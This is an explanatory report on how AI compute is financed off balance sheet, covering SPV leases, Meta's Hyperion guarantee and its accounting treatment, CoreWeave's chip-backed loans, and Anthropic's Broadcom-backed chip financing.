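# Off-balance-sheet financing of AI compute and its effects on frontier labs

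## What is off-balance-sheet compute financing, and why do AI companies use it?

Off-balance-sheet financing lets a company use an asset without reporting the debt that paid for it. In the AI industry, the asset is compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centers used to train and run AI models. A separate company borrows the money, buys or builds the equipment, and charges the AI company to use it. The lenders have a claim on that separate company. The AI company's accounts show rent, or only a promise to pay future rent, instead of a loan.

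Three groups of companies use these arrangements. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. The groups overlap because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's money, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no hyperscaler parent.

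### The basic terms

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a given date. Debt is money the company must repay on a schedule, with interest, however the business is doing. Equity is what remains for the owners after subtracting liabilities from assets, and the word also covers money investors put in without any promise of repayment. A company with a lot of debt for its size has high leverage, so a modest fall in the value of its assets can eliminate the owners' equity and leave too little to repay the lenders. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P Global Ratings grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debt. The higher grades are called "investment grade", and a company that drops below them usually pays noticeably more to borrow.

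A special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company that exists for a single transaction. It owns the asset and owes the debt. The SPV rents the asset to a tenant under a lease, a contract to use the asset for a set period, and its lenders rely on the rent for repayment. If they doubt the tenant, they may ask for a guarantee, a third party's promise to pay if the tenant does not. When a stronger company makes this promise, people in the industry often call it a backstop. Sometimes that company sells the chips, which makes the guarantee a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier provides loans, investments or guarantees to help customers buy its products. The lenders are often investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, and their loans are known as private credit.

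### Four ways to get $10 billion of chips

A hypothetical lab has $12 billion in cash, no debts and no other assets, and it needs $10 billion of chips. Those chips would equip a site drawing roughly 360 megawatts, based on the cost estimates for a large training campus in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

The lab can pay cash, which leaves it with $10 billion of chips, no debt and $2 billion for everything else. Or it can borrow, which preserves the cash but puts $10 billion of debt on its balance sheet alongside the chips. A young company that loses money may struggle to borrow that much.

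A lab can also rent capacity from a cloud provider. The provider then owns the chips and has to pay for them, while the lab reports the rental fees as an expense each month. The provider will probably want a take-or-pay commitment, which requires the lab to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. This commitment can run to billions of dollars, and the lab discloses it in a note to its accounts.

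The last option is a lease from an SPV. Suppose investors put in $1 billion of equity and lenders provide $9 billion. The SPV buys the chips and leases them to the lab for $2.4 billion a year. Five payments would repay the $10 billion with annual interest of about 6.4%. If the lab signs for all five years, the accounting rules treat the lease much like a purchase on credit, and the lab records a liability of about $10 billion once the chips arrive. If it signs for two years with a right to renew, and renewal is not close to certain, it records only the present value of two payments, about $4.4 billion, even though the chips and the yearly rent are the same. The SPV's $9 billion of debt stays off the lab's balance sheet unless the lab controls the SPV.

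| Choice | Cash left | Chips among the lab's assets | Debt or lease liability | What the balance sheet omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cash | $2bn | $10bn | None | Nothing |
| Borrow | $12bn | $10bn | $10bn | Future interest |
| Rent from a cloud provider | $12bn | None | None | Minimum payments under the contract |
| Lease from an SPV for two years | $12bn | A right of use worth $4.4bn | $4.4bn | The SPV's $9bn of debt, and rent after year two |

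*The lab's position on the day the chips arrive, before any payments. Its equity is $12 billion in every row.*

The lab may not renew its two-year lease, which would leave the SPV's lenders with a claim on used chips of uncertain value. A June 2026 deal shows one way to protect lenders against that risk. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing capacity, as the economist Stefan Hepp describes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* The SPV bought chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the outstanding debt.

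### Why the industry needs outside money

Until about 2024, the big technology companies could pay for most of their data centers from operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in. Capital spending by the five hyperscalers was about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 it was more than $400 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's count and about $380 billion by Hepp's, a difference that probably reflects what each includes. Both expected it to roughly double in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

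The latest results bear this out, except at Microsoft. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together put over $210 billion into capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion. Their combined free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's twelve-month figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

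The date when spending overtook cash flow depends on the firms and period measured. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, puts it in the third quarter of 2025 for the largest tech firms. The direction is less uncertain. Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $1 trillion in 2027 and to rely more on debt, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026).

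Much of this borrowing is visible. By Hepp's count, the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of ordinary corporate bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they had already passed the 2025 figure by the middle of 2026. But in the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' additional compute will cost about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, more than half of it from outside capital. Private credit accounts for about $800 billion of the expected debt and corporate bonds for only about $200 billion. In *Financing the AI boom*, Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) likewise concluded in January that the sums involved would force a shift from cash flow to debt.

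In his September version, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the whole US buildout at $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports his figures for earlier booms as 2.24% for the railroads from 1870 to 1890 and 1.10% for telecom and fiber from 1996 to 2003. On these figures, as a share of GDP, the AI boom would be about 1.6 times the size of the railroad boom and more than three times that of the telecom boom.

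The comparison calls for some caution because the AI figure is a scenario, with most of the spending still to come, while the figures for past booms are historical. The scenario assumes that 183 gigawatts of new capacity will start operating by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh has also said that the historical figures use different bases. The railroad figure excludes locomotives and rolling stock, whereas about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, arguably the closest equivalent to rolling stock. A like-for-like comparison would narrow the gap, though it is unclear by how much. Van Nieuwerburgh said in an interview, summarized in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, that even with real economic growth of 4% a year, AI's share of GDP would fall only to about 3%.

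### Why keep the debt somewhere else?

Off-balance-sheet financing can cost more than borrowing directly, so the need for outside money does not by itself explain why companies use it. Meta had outside investors finance most of its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, although it could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. According to Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the project's debt carries an interest rate at least one percentage point above what Meta would have paid, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the deal. Meta presumably expected benefits that justified the extra cost.

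A company may use off-balance-sheet financing to protect its credit rating. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), these structures let hyperscalers build without raising their leverage ratios or damaging the measures on which their ratings depend. The benefit is limited because rating agencies know about the structures. Moody's adds up the off-balance-sheet commitments itself and treats them as essential to judging the companies' credit.

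Van Nieuwerburgh puts more weight on share prices. Investors pay more per dollar of profit for software companies, which can grow without buying much equipment, than for companies that own infrastructure. In his account, which Markus' Academy's *Data Centers* summarizes, hyperscalers move buildings and debt into SPVs partly to keep the higher valuation of software companies. The companies may see it differently. Investors do seem sensitive to the spending: Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results showed negative free cash flow. Those results also missed forecasts and showed slower growth in search advertising, so the fall is weak evidence for any single cause. Part of Meta's extra interest may also have bought flexibility, since its leases let it leave early, at a price.

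Speed is a more practical motive. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb regard power, not capital, as the main constraint on new data centers. Projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations. A developer that already has a connected site can therefore offer power that a hyperscaler could not quickly buy with its own cash, which is why some former cryptocurrency miners have become data-center landlords. Rented capacity can still arrive late, however. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

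A hyperscaler that uses an SPV can choose among several sources of money, but an independent lab may have no other source on this scale, because few lenders would finance it without help. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, and he judged that neither could support large infrastructure financing alone. A landlord treats a long data-center lease much as an investor treats a corporate bond, and wants a tenant who will still be paying in fifteen years. So the labs buy compute from hyperscalers, who sign the leases or own the buildings, and in effect the labs rely on the hyperscalers' credit. Labs can also rely on a supplier's guarantee. Because Broadcom gave one in the Anthropic deal, the senior lenders, who are repaid first, could charge a rate close to what Broadcom itself would pay.

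### How much the companies have promised

The largest published total is Moody's September 2026 count of about $2.8 trillion in AI-related obligations that the five hyperscalers keep off their balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). 杨's *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* breaks down the total. Leases on data centers that do not yet exist were more than $1 trillion, up from $662 billion a year earlier. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services later, had roughly tripled to $1.57 trillion, and guarantees had risen from $51 billion to $137 billion. All of this complies with US accounting rules, which do not count a promise as a liability until the obligation has arisen. Moody's notes that some of the commitments will never turn into cash payments.

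Other counts are quite different. Hepp cites an S&P figure of about $675 billion for leases the hyperscalers have signed but that have not begun. By November, *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) put such leases at about $1.3 trillion for the same five companies. Much of the gap is probably due to timing. S&P's number is close to Moody's year-earlier figure, and the companies were signing leases so fast that a total could be well out of date within two quarters. The totals also depend on what is counted. At the end of September, Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in a category that mixes leases yet to begin with "other obligations".

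These totals shouldn't be added together, because the S&P, Moody's and November lease figures describe largely the same leases. Adding the leases to the debt of the SPVs and developers that receive the rent also double-counts, because the rent repays the debt. In the $10 billion example, the SPV owes $9 billion, the lab has promised $4.8 billion of rent over two years, and a supplier might guarantee the whole $9 billion. Adding these together would give $22.8 billion of obligations for $10 billion of chips. When a data center opens, its lease moves from the footnotes to the tenant's balance sheet, so the off-balance-sheet total can fall while reported liabilities grow.

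Even the debt that lenders have already paid out is hard to count. Hepp's estimates for project loans, asset-backed securities, private credit and loans against chips total about $545 billion, excluding the hyperscalers' own bonds, though he says the private-credit figure is his own estimate and not an observed total. Van Nieuwerburgh, in the October interview, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of debt in such structures. The rating agencies have better access than most outsiders, but they are not sure either. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that the largest hyperscalers may carry more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*.

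## How can a company use a data center without reporting the debt that built it?

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a useful example because Meta has published the main terms and its auditor has commented on the accounting. In October 2025, outside investors borrowed about $27 billion to build it, relying largely on Meta's promises, none of which appears as debt on Meta's balance sheet. Several accounting rules together produce this result. Meta concluded that it does not control the company that owns the campus, so it leaves out that company's debt. It leaves out most of the rent it may eventually pay because it has signed for only four years. It records nothing for a guarantee of up to $28 billion because it does not expect to pay.

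### The deal

Meta began building the Hyperion data center by itself. It then moved the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta (2025) estimated development costs at about $27 billion, which the two sides will pay in proportion to their stakes. Meta is managing construction and will then manage the property and rent all of it from the joint venture.

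The $27 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the campus's capacity at about 2 gigawatts. At the typical costs per megawatt he gives, a site that size needs roughly $26 billion of buildings and power infrastructure, plus $56 billion of computing equipment. The plans have also grown, and by July 2026 Hyperion's expected cost had passed $50 billion, up from $10 billion less than two years earlier (Stan, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*).

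An SPV called Beignet borrowed the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds that yield 6.58% and mature in 2049. Only S&P rated the bonds, giving them an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new* that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

Accounts differ on whether Beignet is the joint venture itself. Van Nieuwerburgh and Goldman both say it is. But Meta described the debt as a source of Blue Owl's contribution to the venture, as did Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*. By that description, Beignet belongs to Blue Owl's side and borrowed to pay for the 80% stake.

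This may also explain why sources give different figures for the equity. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported about $2.5 billion of equity alongside the debt, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of Blue Owl's stake at the same amount. Meta said the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The $7 billion probably includes some of the borrowed money, while the $2.5 billion is what investors put in themselves. Meta took about $3 billion out of the venture when the deal closed. Either way, the project has very little equity for its size. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that debt is about 90% of the project's asset value, compared with 25% for Meta itself at the end of 2025, based on the book value of Meta's equity.

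### How the guarantee works

The bondholders are owed payments until 2049, but Meta rents for four years at a time. Its leases start in 2029, and it can renew them up to four times, for 20 years in all. At each renewal date, it can give up all or part of the campus. The first four years of rent come to about $12.3 billion, which is far too little to repay the bonds.

Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

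If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus sold for $14 billion, Meta would owe the venture the $6 billion difference, subject to a cap. If the campus sold for $22 billion, Meta would owe nothing. At Hyperion, the guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the bonds, and falls over time. Meta's payment can never exceed the guaranteed value, and would reach it only if the campus were worthless. Other conditions apply that Meta did not spell out when it announced the deal.

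The guarantee covers only the first 16 years of operations, until about 2045, while the bonds run until 2049. Meta's last chance to leave before the bonds mature is the renewal date at the end of year 16, when the guarantee should still apply. If Meta renews then, it owes rent for the final four years. The lenders can therefore expect either more rent or a claim under the guarantee at every point where Meta could leave, which is why Van Nieuwerburgh regards the lease and guarantee together as close to a single long lease.

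### Does Meta control the venture?

A company must report another entity's assets and debts as its own if it controls that entity, a rule called consolidation. Control of an ordinary company usually means holding most of its votes. Votes are a weaker sign of who controls an SPV, because contracts settle most of what it does. US rules therefore apply a different test to a "variable interest entity". Under ASC 810, as excerpted by PwC, an entity falls into this category if, among other cases, its equity investors as a group lack any one of three things: the power to direct its most important activities, the obligation to absorb its losses, or the right to its remaining profits.

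A company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and could bear losses or receive gains that are significant to the entity. Meta owns a fifth of the venture and has guaranteed up to $28 billion of its value, so it is hard to dispute that Meta meets the second condition. Whether Meta must consolidate the venture therefore depends on whether it can direct the activities that most affect the venture's performance.

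In its 2025 annual report, which IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) quotes, Meta said that it lacked the power to direct the venture's most significant activities. It judged these to be decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants or selling individual buildings. Meta does not control those decisions. It does manage construction and the property, but it judged that these tasks matter less to the venture's results.

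A reasonable argument supports this view. While Meta is the tenant, the leases largely determine the venture's income, and a property manager can do little to change it. The large gains or losses would come after Meta left, when someone had to find another use for the campus. But remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to leave. Its guarantee would also cover much of the loss from a poor sale. Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* has argued that some of Meta's assumptions are implausible for a campus built so closely around its own needs. *Beyond the hype*, from the financial newsletters deepquarry and McKenna, summarizes his criticism but takes no position on whether the accounting is right.

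Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment and gave the accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning it found them fairly presented under accounting rules. But EY also listed the decision as a "critical audit matter", a label for material items that require especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment by the auditor. EY attributed the difficulty to the "significant judgment required" in identifying the venture's most important activities.

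Weil called this a red flag, and IFR, a trade publication on capital markets, read it as the sign of a borderline call. But deepquarry and McKenna point out that nothing in the auditing standard links such a label to questionable accounting, and that most of these items mark areas that are hard to audit. They still think this one deserves attention because it was new for Meta and concerned an unusual transaction. EY's statement is good evidence that the result depended on judgment, but weak evidence that Meta judged wrongly. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had raised the same general issue in December 2025, when they told accountants that AI data centers required careful evaluation of who holds the power.

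Commentators generally expect that if Meta had to consolidate the venture, billions of dollars of debt would move onto its balance sheet. But if Beignet, which issued the bonds, belongs to Blue Owl's side of the venture, Meta might instead report the whole campus as an asset, together with a large outside ownership interest.

### When does the rent reach the balance sheet?

A company that does not consolidate its landlord still has to account for its lease. ASC 842, the US lease standard, requires tenants to record a liability for almost every lease longer than a year, including operating leases, which accountants treat as payment for using an asset rather than as a purchase of it. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's count from early 2026 that put hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion was not yet on their balance sheets.

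Hyperion has added nothing so far, partly because a tenant does not record a lease liability until the commencement date, when the owner makes the property available. For Hyperion, that will be in 2029.

The more lasting reason is the length of the lease. As with the hypothetical lab's two-year lease, the liability covers only the years the tenant cannot cancel, plus any renewal periods the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use. Merely expecting to renew does not meet that standard. Accountants look for something that would make leaving costly, such as unusually cheap rent or expensive improvements to the building. Meta's commitment covers only the initial four years.

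If the $12.3 billion of rent is spread evenly over four years, at about $3.1 billion a year, and Meta discounts it at 5.5%, the lease liability in 2029 would be about $10.8 billion. If Meta had to count all 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $37 billion. Each renewal would add another four years of rent, but by then Meta would have paid most or all of the rent for the previous four. Over 20 years, Meta could pay about $62 billion in rent without often reporting a lease liability much above $11 billion.

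Meta seems likely to stay beyond the first four years because it would have tens of billions of dollars of equipment on the campus. However, the original chips would be aging by 2033, and Meta would have to decide whether to buy replacements for the same buildings. This makes the first renewal date a more natural point to leave than it would be for a factory, though it doesn't show that leaving is likely.

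Weil has also questioned whether another tenant could use the campus. Under the lease standard, a company cannot classify a lease as an operating lease if the asset is so specialized that the owner would have no other use for it. If the campus is that specialized, Meta would have to report the lease and its costs differently, but this alone would not add 16 years of rent.

### When does the guarantee count?

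Under US rules, many guarantors must record the fair value of a guarantee on the day they give it. But a tenant that guarantees the value of a leased building adds the guarantee to its lease liability only to the extent that payment is probable, which in practice means well above an even chance. A 30% chance of having to pay $6 billion, for example, has an expected cost of $1.8 billion but can add nothing to the liability. Meta judged that payment was not probable, so it has recorded no liability for its guarantee.

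Meta can be right both that it is not reasonably certain to stay and that it will probably not have to pay for leaving. If it has a 60% chance of renewing, and a 50% chance of owing money if it does not renew, its chance of having to pay for leaving is only 20%. Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the case when he writes that either the future rent or the guarantee is certain to become a liability, because Meta could leave a campus worth more than the guaranteed amount and owe neither.

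Meta does disclose the possible total. At the end of 2025, it put its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.95 billion.

| Part of the exposure | Amount | When it reaches Meta's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Residual value guarantee | About $28bn | If payment becomes probable |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.3bn | From 2029, at present value |
| Meta's remaining share of development costs | About $3.8bn | As Meta pays it in |
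| Meta's investment so far | $1.8bn | Already there, as an asset |

*The figure for development costs is what remains after subtracting the other amounts from the total.*

IFR asked how something can be off the balance sheet "while being so clearly on risk". This is possible because a balance sheet does not measure the worst case. Meta would lose the full $45.95 billion only if it paid all its rent and its share of the construction costs for a campus that turned out to have no value. The figure is therefore a poor forecast of losses, but it does show how much Meta has promised.

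### What does the structure cost?

One extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion costs about $270 million in the first year. If the vehicle owed the full amount for all 24 years, the extra interest would total about $6.5 billion. Repaying some of the debt earlier would lower that total, which is consistent with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of more than $5 billion. The vehicle pays this interest, but Meta bears the cost through its rent.

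Goldman noted that the 6.58% yield was closer to that of high-yield, or "junk", bonds, despite the A+ rating. The bonds' early trading suggests that Beignet paid more than it needed to. According to IFR, their price rose by about 10 points when trading began, or about $2.7 billion across the whole issue. For bonds this long, a gain of that size would lower the yield by roughly one percentage point, but it would not reduce the interest Beignet had already agreed to pay. Investors seem to have quickly concluded that the debt was almost as safe as Meta's own. Beignet therefore probably paid some of the extra interest because the issue was very large and unfamiliar, and later borrowers with similar backing might pay less.

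### Regulatory arbitrage or real flexibility?

Van Nieuwerburgh calls the accounting a form of regulatory arbitrage, meaning that the deal exploits a gap between what the rules count and what the company has taken on. In his view, the leases and guarantee together come close to a 20-year obligation, which Meta's reported leverage understates until Meta either renews or pays.

*The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article by Sa-Pyung Sean Shin in The Straits Times, compares Hyperion with the risks that companies moved off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the accounting better than the funding. Many of the vehicles that failed in that crisis held long-term assets but relied on short-term borrowing, which they could not replace when lenders panicked. Hyperion's bonds run for about 24 years, so its lenders can't demand their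 money back just because they are worried.

Meta defends the arrangement by saying that the four-year lease terms give it "long-term strategic flexibility" and that the guarantee balances this in a cost-efficient way. It disclosed the leases and the guarantee when it announced the deal, and analysts can add the obligations back to Meta's reported debt. But the announcement left out the size of the guarantee, and in February 2026 Moody's complained of "limitations" in what hyperscalers disclose about such commitments. Whether regulators should require more disclosure is a separate question from whether Meta followed the current rules.

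Meta's right to leave protects it much better against its own mistakes than against a slump in the industry. If Meta's plans change while other companies still want the capacity, it can hand back a building and owe little or nothing, whereas under a 20-year lease it would have to keep paying or find a subtenant. But if demand for AI compute falls everywhere, the campus will lose value just when Meta wants to leave, and the guarantee could cost Meta much of what it saves in rent. The accounts do not distinguish between these two situations, and this seems to be the strongest part of Van Nieuwerburgh's argument.

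### Which later deals used the design?

Sean McDevitt, whose consulting firm advised Meta on Hyperion, told Goldman that the deal was "replicable" and expected others to imitate it. IFR was more doubtful. Another company could copy the contracts, but its auditor might judge control differently.

The closest copy so far is Meta's own venture with BlackRock, announced in July 2026, for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, that will start to open in 2028 (Meta 2026). BlackRock's funds take 80% and Meta keeps 20%. The campus will cost about $14 billion, and the financing includes $12.5 billion of debt. Meta again rents for four years, with four options to extend, and guarantees the campus's value for the first 16 years. The guarantee starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, as at Hyperion. This time, Meta stated the size of the guarantee and the payment formula in the announcement.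 Investors were willing to finance the structure again, but the deal doesn't resolve IFR's doubt about companies with other auditors.

Anthropic's chip deal of June 2026 changed the design more, because Broadcom, rather than the tenant, provides the protection against a fall in the asset's value. The collateral is also different, because chips lose value much faster than buildings and power lines.

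## How are AI chips financed when they lose value so quickly?

Lenders try not to depend on what used chips would sell for. They want their money back within about five years, often lend less than the chips cost, and look for a customer or guarantor that is likely to keep paying. The chips serve as collateral, which lenders can take and sell if the payments stop, but most of the negotiation is about the payments.

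### Why are chips harder collateral than buildings?

Hyperion's lenders could accept a repayment date in 2049 partly because much of the campus should outlast several generations of computers. When the chips wear out, new ones can use the same land, power connection and cooling. Data centers are still far from ideal collateral. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), an AI data center needs expensive changes before it can do general cloud computing, so it could lose much of its value if demand for AI fell.

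Chips have the same weakness, and they also lose value whenever better ones come out, even if they still work. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same rent, customers should pay about half as much for the old one, and less than half if the old one uses more electricity per task. In his Chicago Booth article, Hepp compares a loan against AI chips to a car loan, except that chips depreciate faster. If several large labs stopped paying at the same time, their lenders might all be selling used chips into the same weak market.

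### How long do chips stay valuable?

Hepp writes that faster AI chips displace older ones every two or three years. CoreWeave, the largest borrower in this market to publish detailed terms, assumes a much longer life. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave spreads the cost of its computing equipment over six years in its accounts, a period it raised from five years in 2023. CoreWeave attributed the change to improvements in hardware, software and data center design.

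A longer assumed life also raises reported profits. For $10 billion of chips, assuming six years instead of five lowers the yearly depreciation expense from $2 billion to about $1.67 billion. This gives CoreWeave a reason to prefer the longer estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Both views could be right, because a chip can stop being the best choice for training the newest models and still earn rent for years by running finished ones. The disagreement is about how much customers will pay for that second use. Customers currently seem to need whatever chips they can get. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes "a compute-constrained environment" in which demand exceeds supply. A shortage like this keeps older chips in use. Scarce electricity may have the opposite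 effect, since an owner with a full building might remove working chips to make room for new ones that earn more from the same power.

Quinn Emanuel wrote in March 2026 that the market value of CoreWeave's older collateral was "declining sharply" at about the time repayments began, but this was a passing remark in a note about legal risks, not a study of prices. Hepp thinks nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth. Today's resale prices might not help lenders much anyway, because they reflect a shortage, and lenders would most likely have to sell in a slump.

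### How do lenders protect themselves?

Lenders can limit their losses without settling this dispute. In August 2026, CoreWeave arranged a loan that covers 70% of the cost of the chips, so the chips can lose 30% of their value before they are worth less than the loan. CoreWeave repays the loan in monthly installments from February 2027 to July 2031, and each payment reduces what lenders would have to recover by selling the chips.

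The table applies similar terms to $10 billion of chips. The lender provides $7 billion, and the borrower repays the principal evenly over four and a half years. In one case the chips lose value evenly over six years, and in the other they are worthless after three.

| Years after delivery | Loan outstanding | Chip value, six-year life | Chip value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.0bn | $10.0bn | $10.0bn |
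| 1 | $5.4bn | $8.3bn | $6.7bn |
| 2 | $3.9bn | $6.7bn | $3.3bn |
| 3 | $2.3bn | $5.0bn | $0 |
| 4 | $0.8bn | $3.3bn | $0 |

*A hypothetical loan. The values ignore the cost of repossessing and selling the chips.*

If the chips last six years, they are always worth more than the outstanding loan. If they last three, the loan exceeds their value before the end of the second year, and by the end of the third the lender is still owed $2.3 billion and the chips are worthless. The three-year case is harsher than Hepp's description, since a chip that newer models have displaced could still be worth something. But it shows why limiting the size of the loan and requiring fast repayment don't fully protect the lender. Lenders also want a contract that lasts about as long as the loan, with a customer that can afford to keep paying even if the chips become obsolete.

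Lenders also usually release the money in stages. CoreWeave's chip loans are delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which let it borrow as equipment arrives. If a delivery is late, lenders have not yet advanced money for chips they couldn't repossess.

### What does CoreWeave pay to borrow?

CoreWeave's recent loans suggest that lenders care a lot about who the customer is. CoreWeave has one $8.5 billion loan for equipment that serves Meta. If Meta stops paying, the lenders can claim that equipment and the contract, but with a few exceptions they have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. On other chip loans, CoreWeave has promised to repay the lenders itself. Cape Fear Advisors took the following rates from CoreWeave's latest quarterly report.

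| CoreWeave debt | Effective interest rate | Main support beyond the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | 7% | Meta's contract |
| DDTL 5.0 | 9% | CoreWeave's guarantee |
| DDTL 5.5, August 2026 | 11% | CoreWeave's guarantee |
| DDTL 1.0, July 2023 | 15% | CoreWeave's guarantee |
| Unsecured notes | 9–10% | CoreWeave's general ability to pay; no equipment pledged |

Lenders can lend against chips and customer contracts at the same time. The chips are collateral for all four DDTLs, and the security for another CoreWeave loan, a $7.5 billion facility from 2024 that cost about 11%, included both. The cheapest loan stands out because its contract is with Meta. CoreWeave's lenders charge less when they rely on Meta's payments alone than when they have CoreWeave's own guarantee.

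The gap between 7% and 15% overstates the benefit, because the most expensive loan dates from 2023, when CoreWeave was a much less established borrower. The Meta loan's rate differs from those of DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 by two to four percentage points, and even that difference might reflect other terms as well as the customer.

Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes have no claim on particular chips, yet they charge about the same interest rate as lenders who do. This suggests that lenders don't give CoreWeave a large discount for pledging its chips, though the comparison is rough because the loans and notes differ in length and fees.

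The latest deal is a $4.3 billion chip-backed loan to CoreWeave. Its interest rate is three percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate, a US benchmark, so CoreWeave's payments will rise and fall with that benchmark (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*).

### How does the Anthropic chip deal work?

Anthropic's June 2026 deal is larger than any of these loans, and the borrower is an SPV instead of an operating company. The SPV, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay its lenders. *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (2026), by Paul, Weiss, Apollo's law firm on the deal, called it the largest private financing ever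 completed.

Broadcom made some of the arrangements before the investors joined. It said in its quarterly report that on June 8 an "investor partner" took over existing agreements to buy the racks, along with the related customer leases. It did not name the investor or the customer, but the date, the length of the leases and the size of the guarantee match the Anthropic deal. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up the SPV, and other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz.

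According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the SPV receives the money in about 16 payments over a little more than a year, timed to match deliveries, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. The racks are going into data centers run by Fluidstack, a neocloud whose rent Google partly guarantees.

The lenders hold three tranches, which are layers of debt with different places in the order of repayment:

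| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

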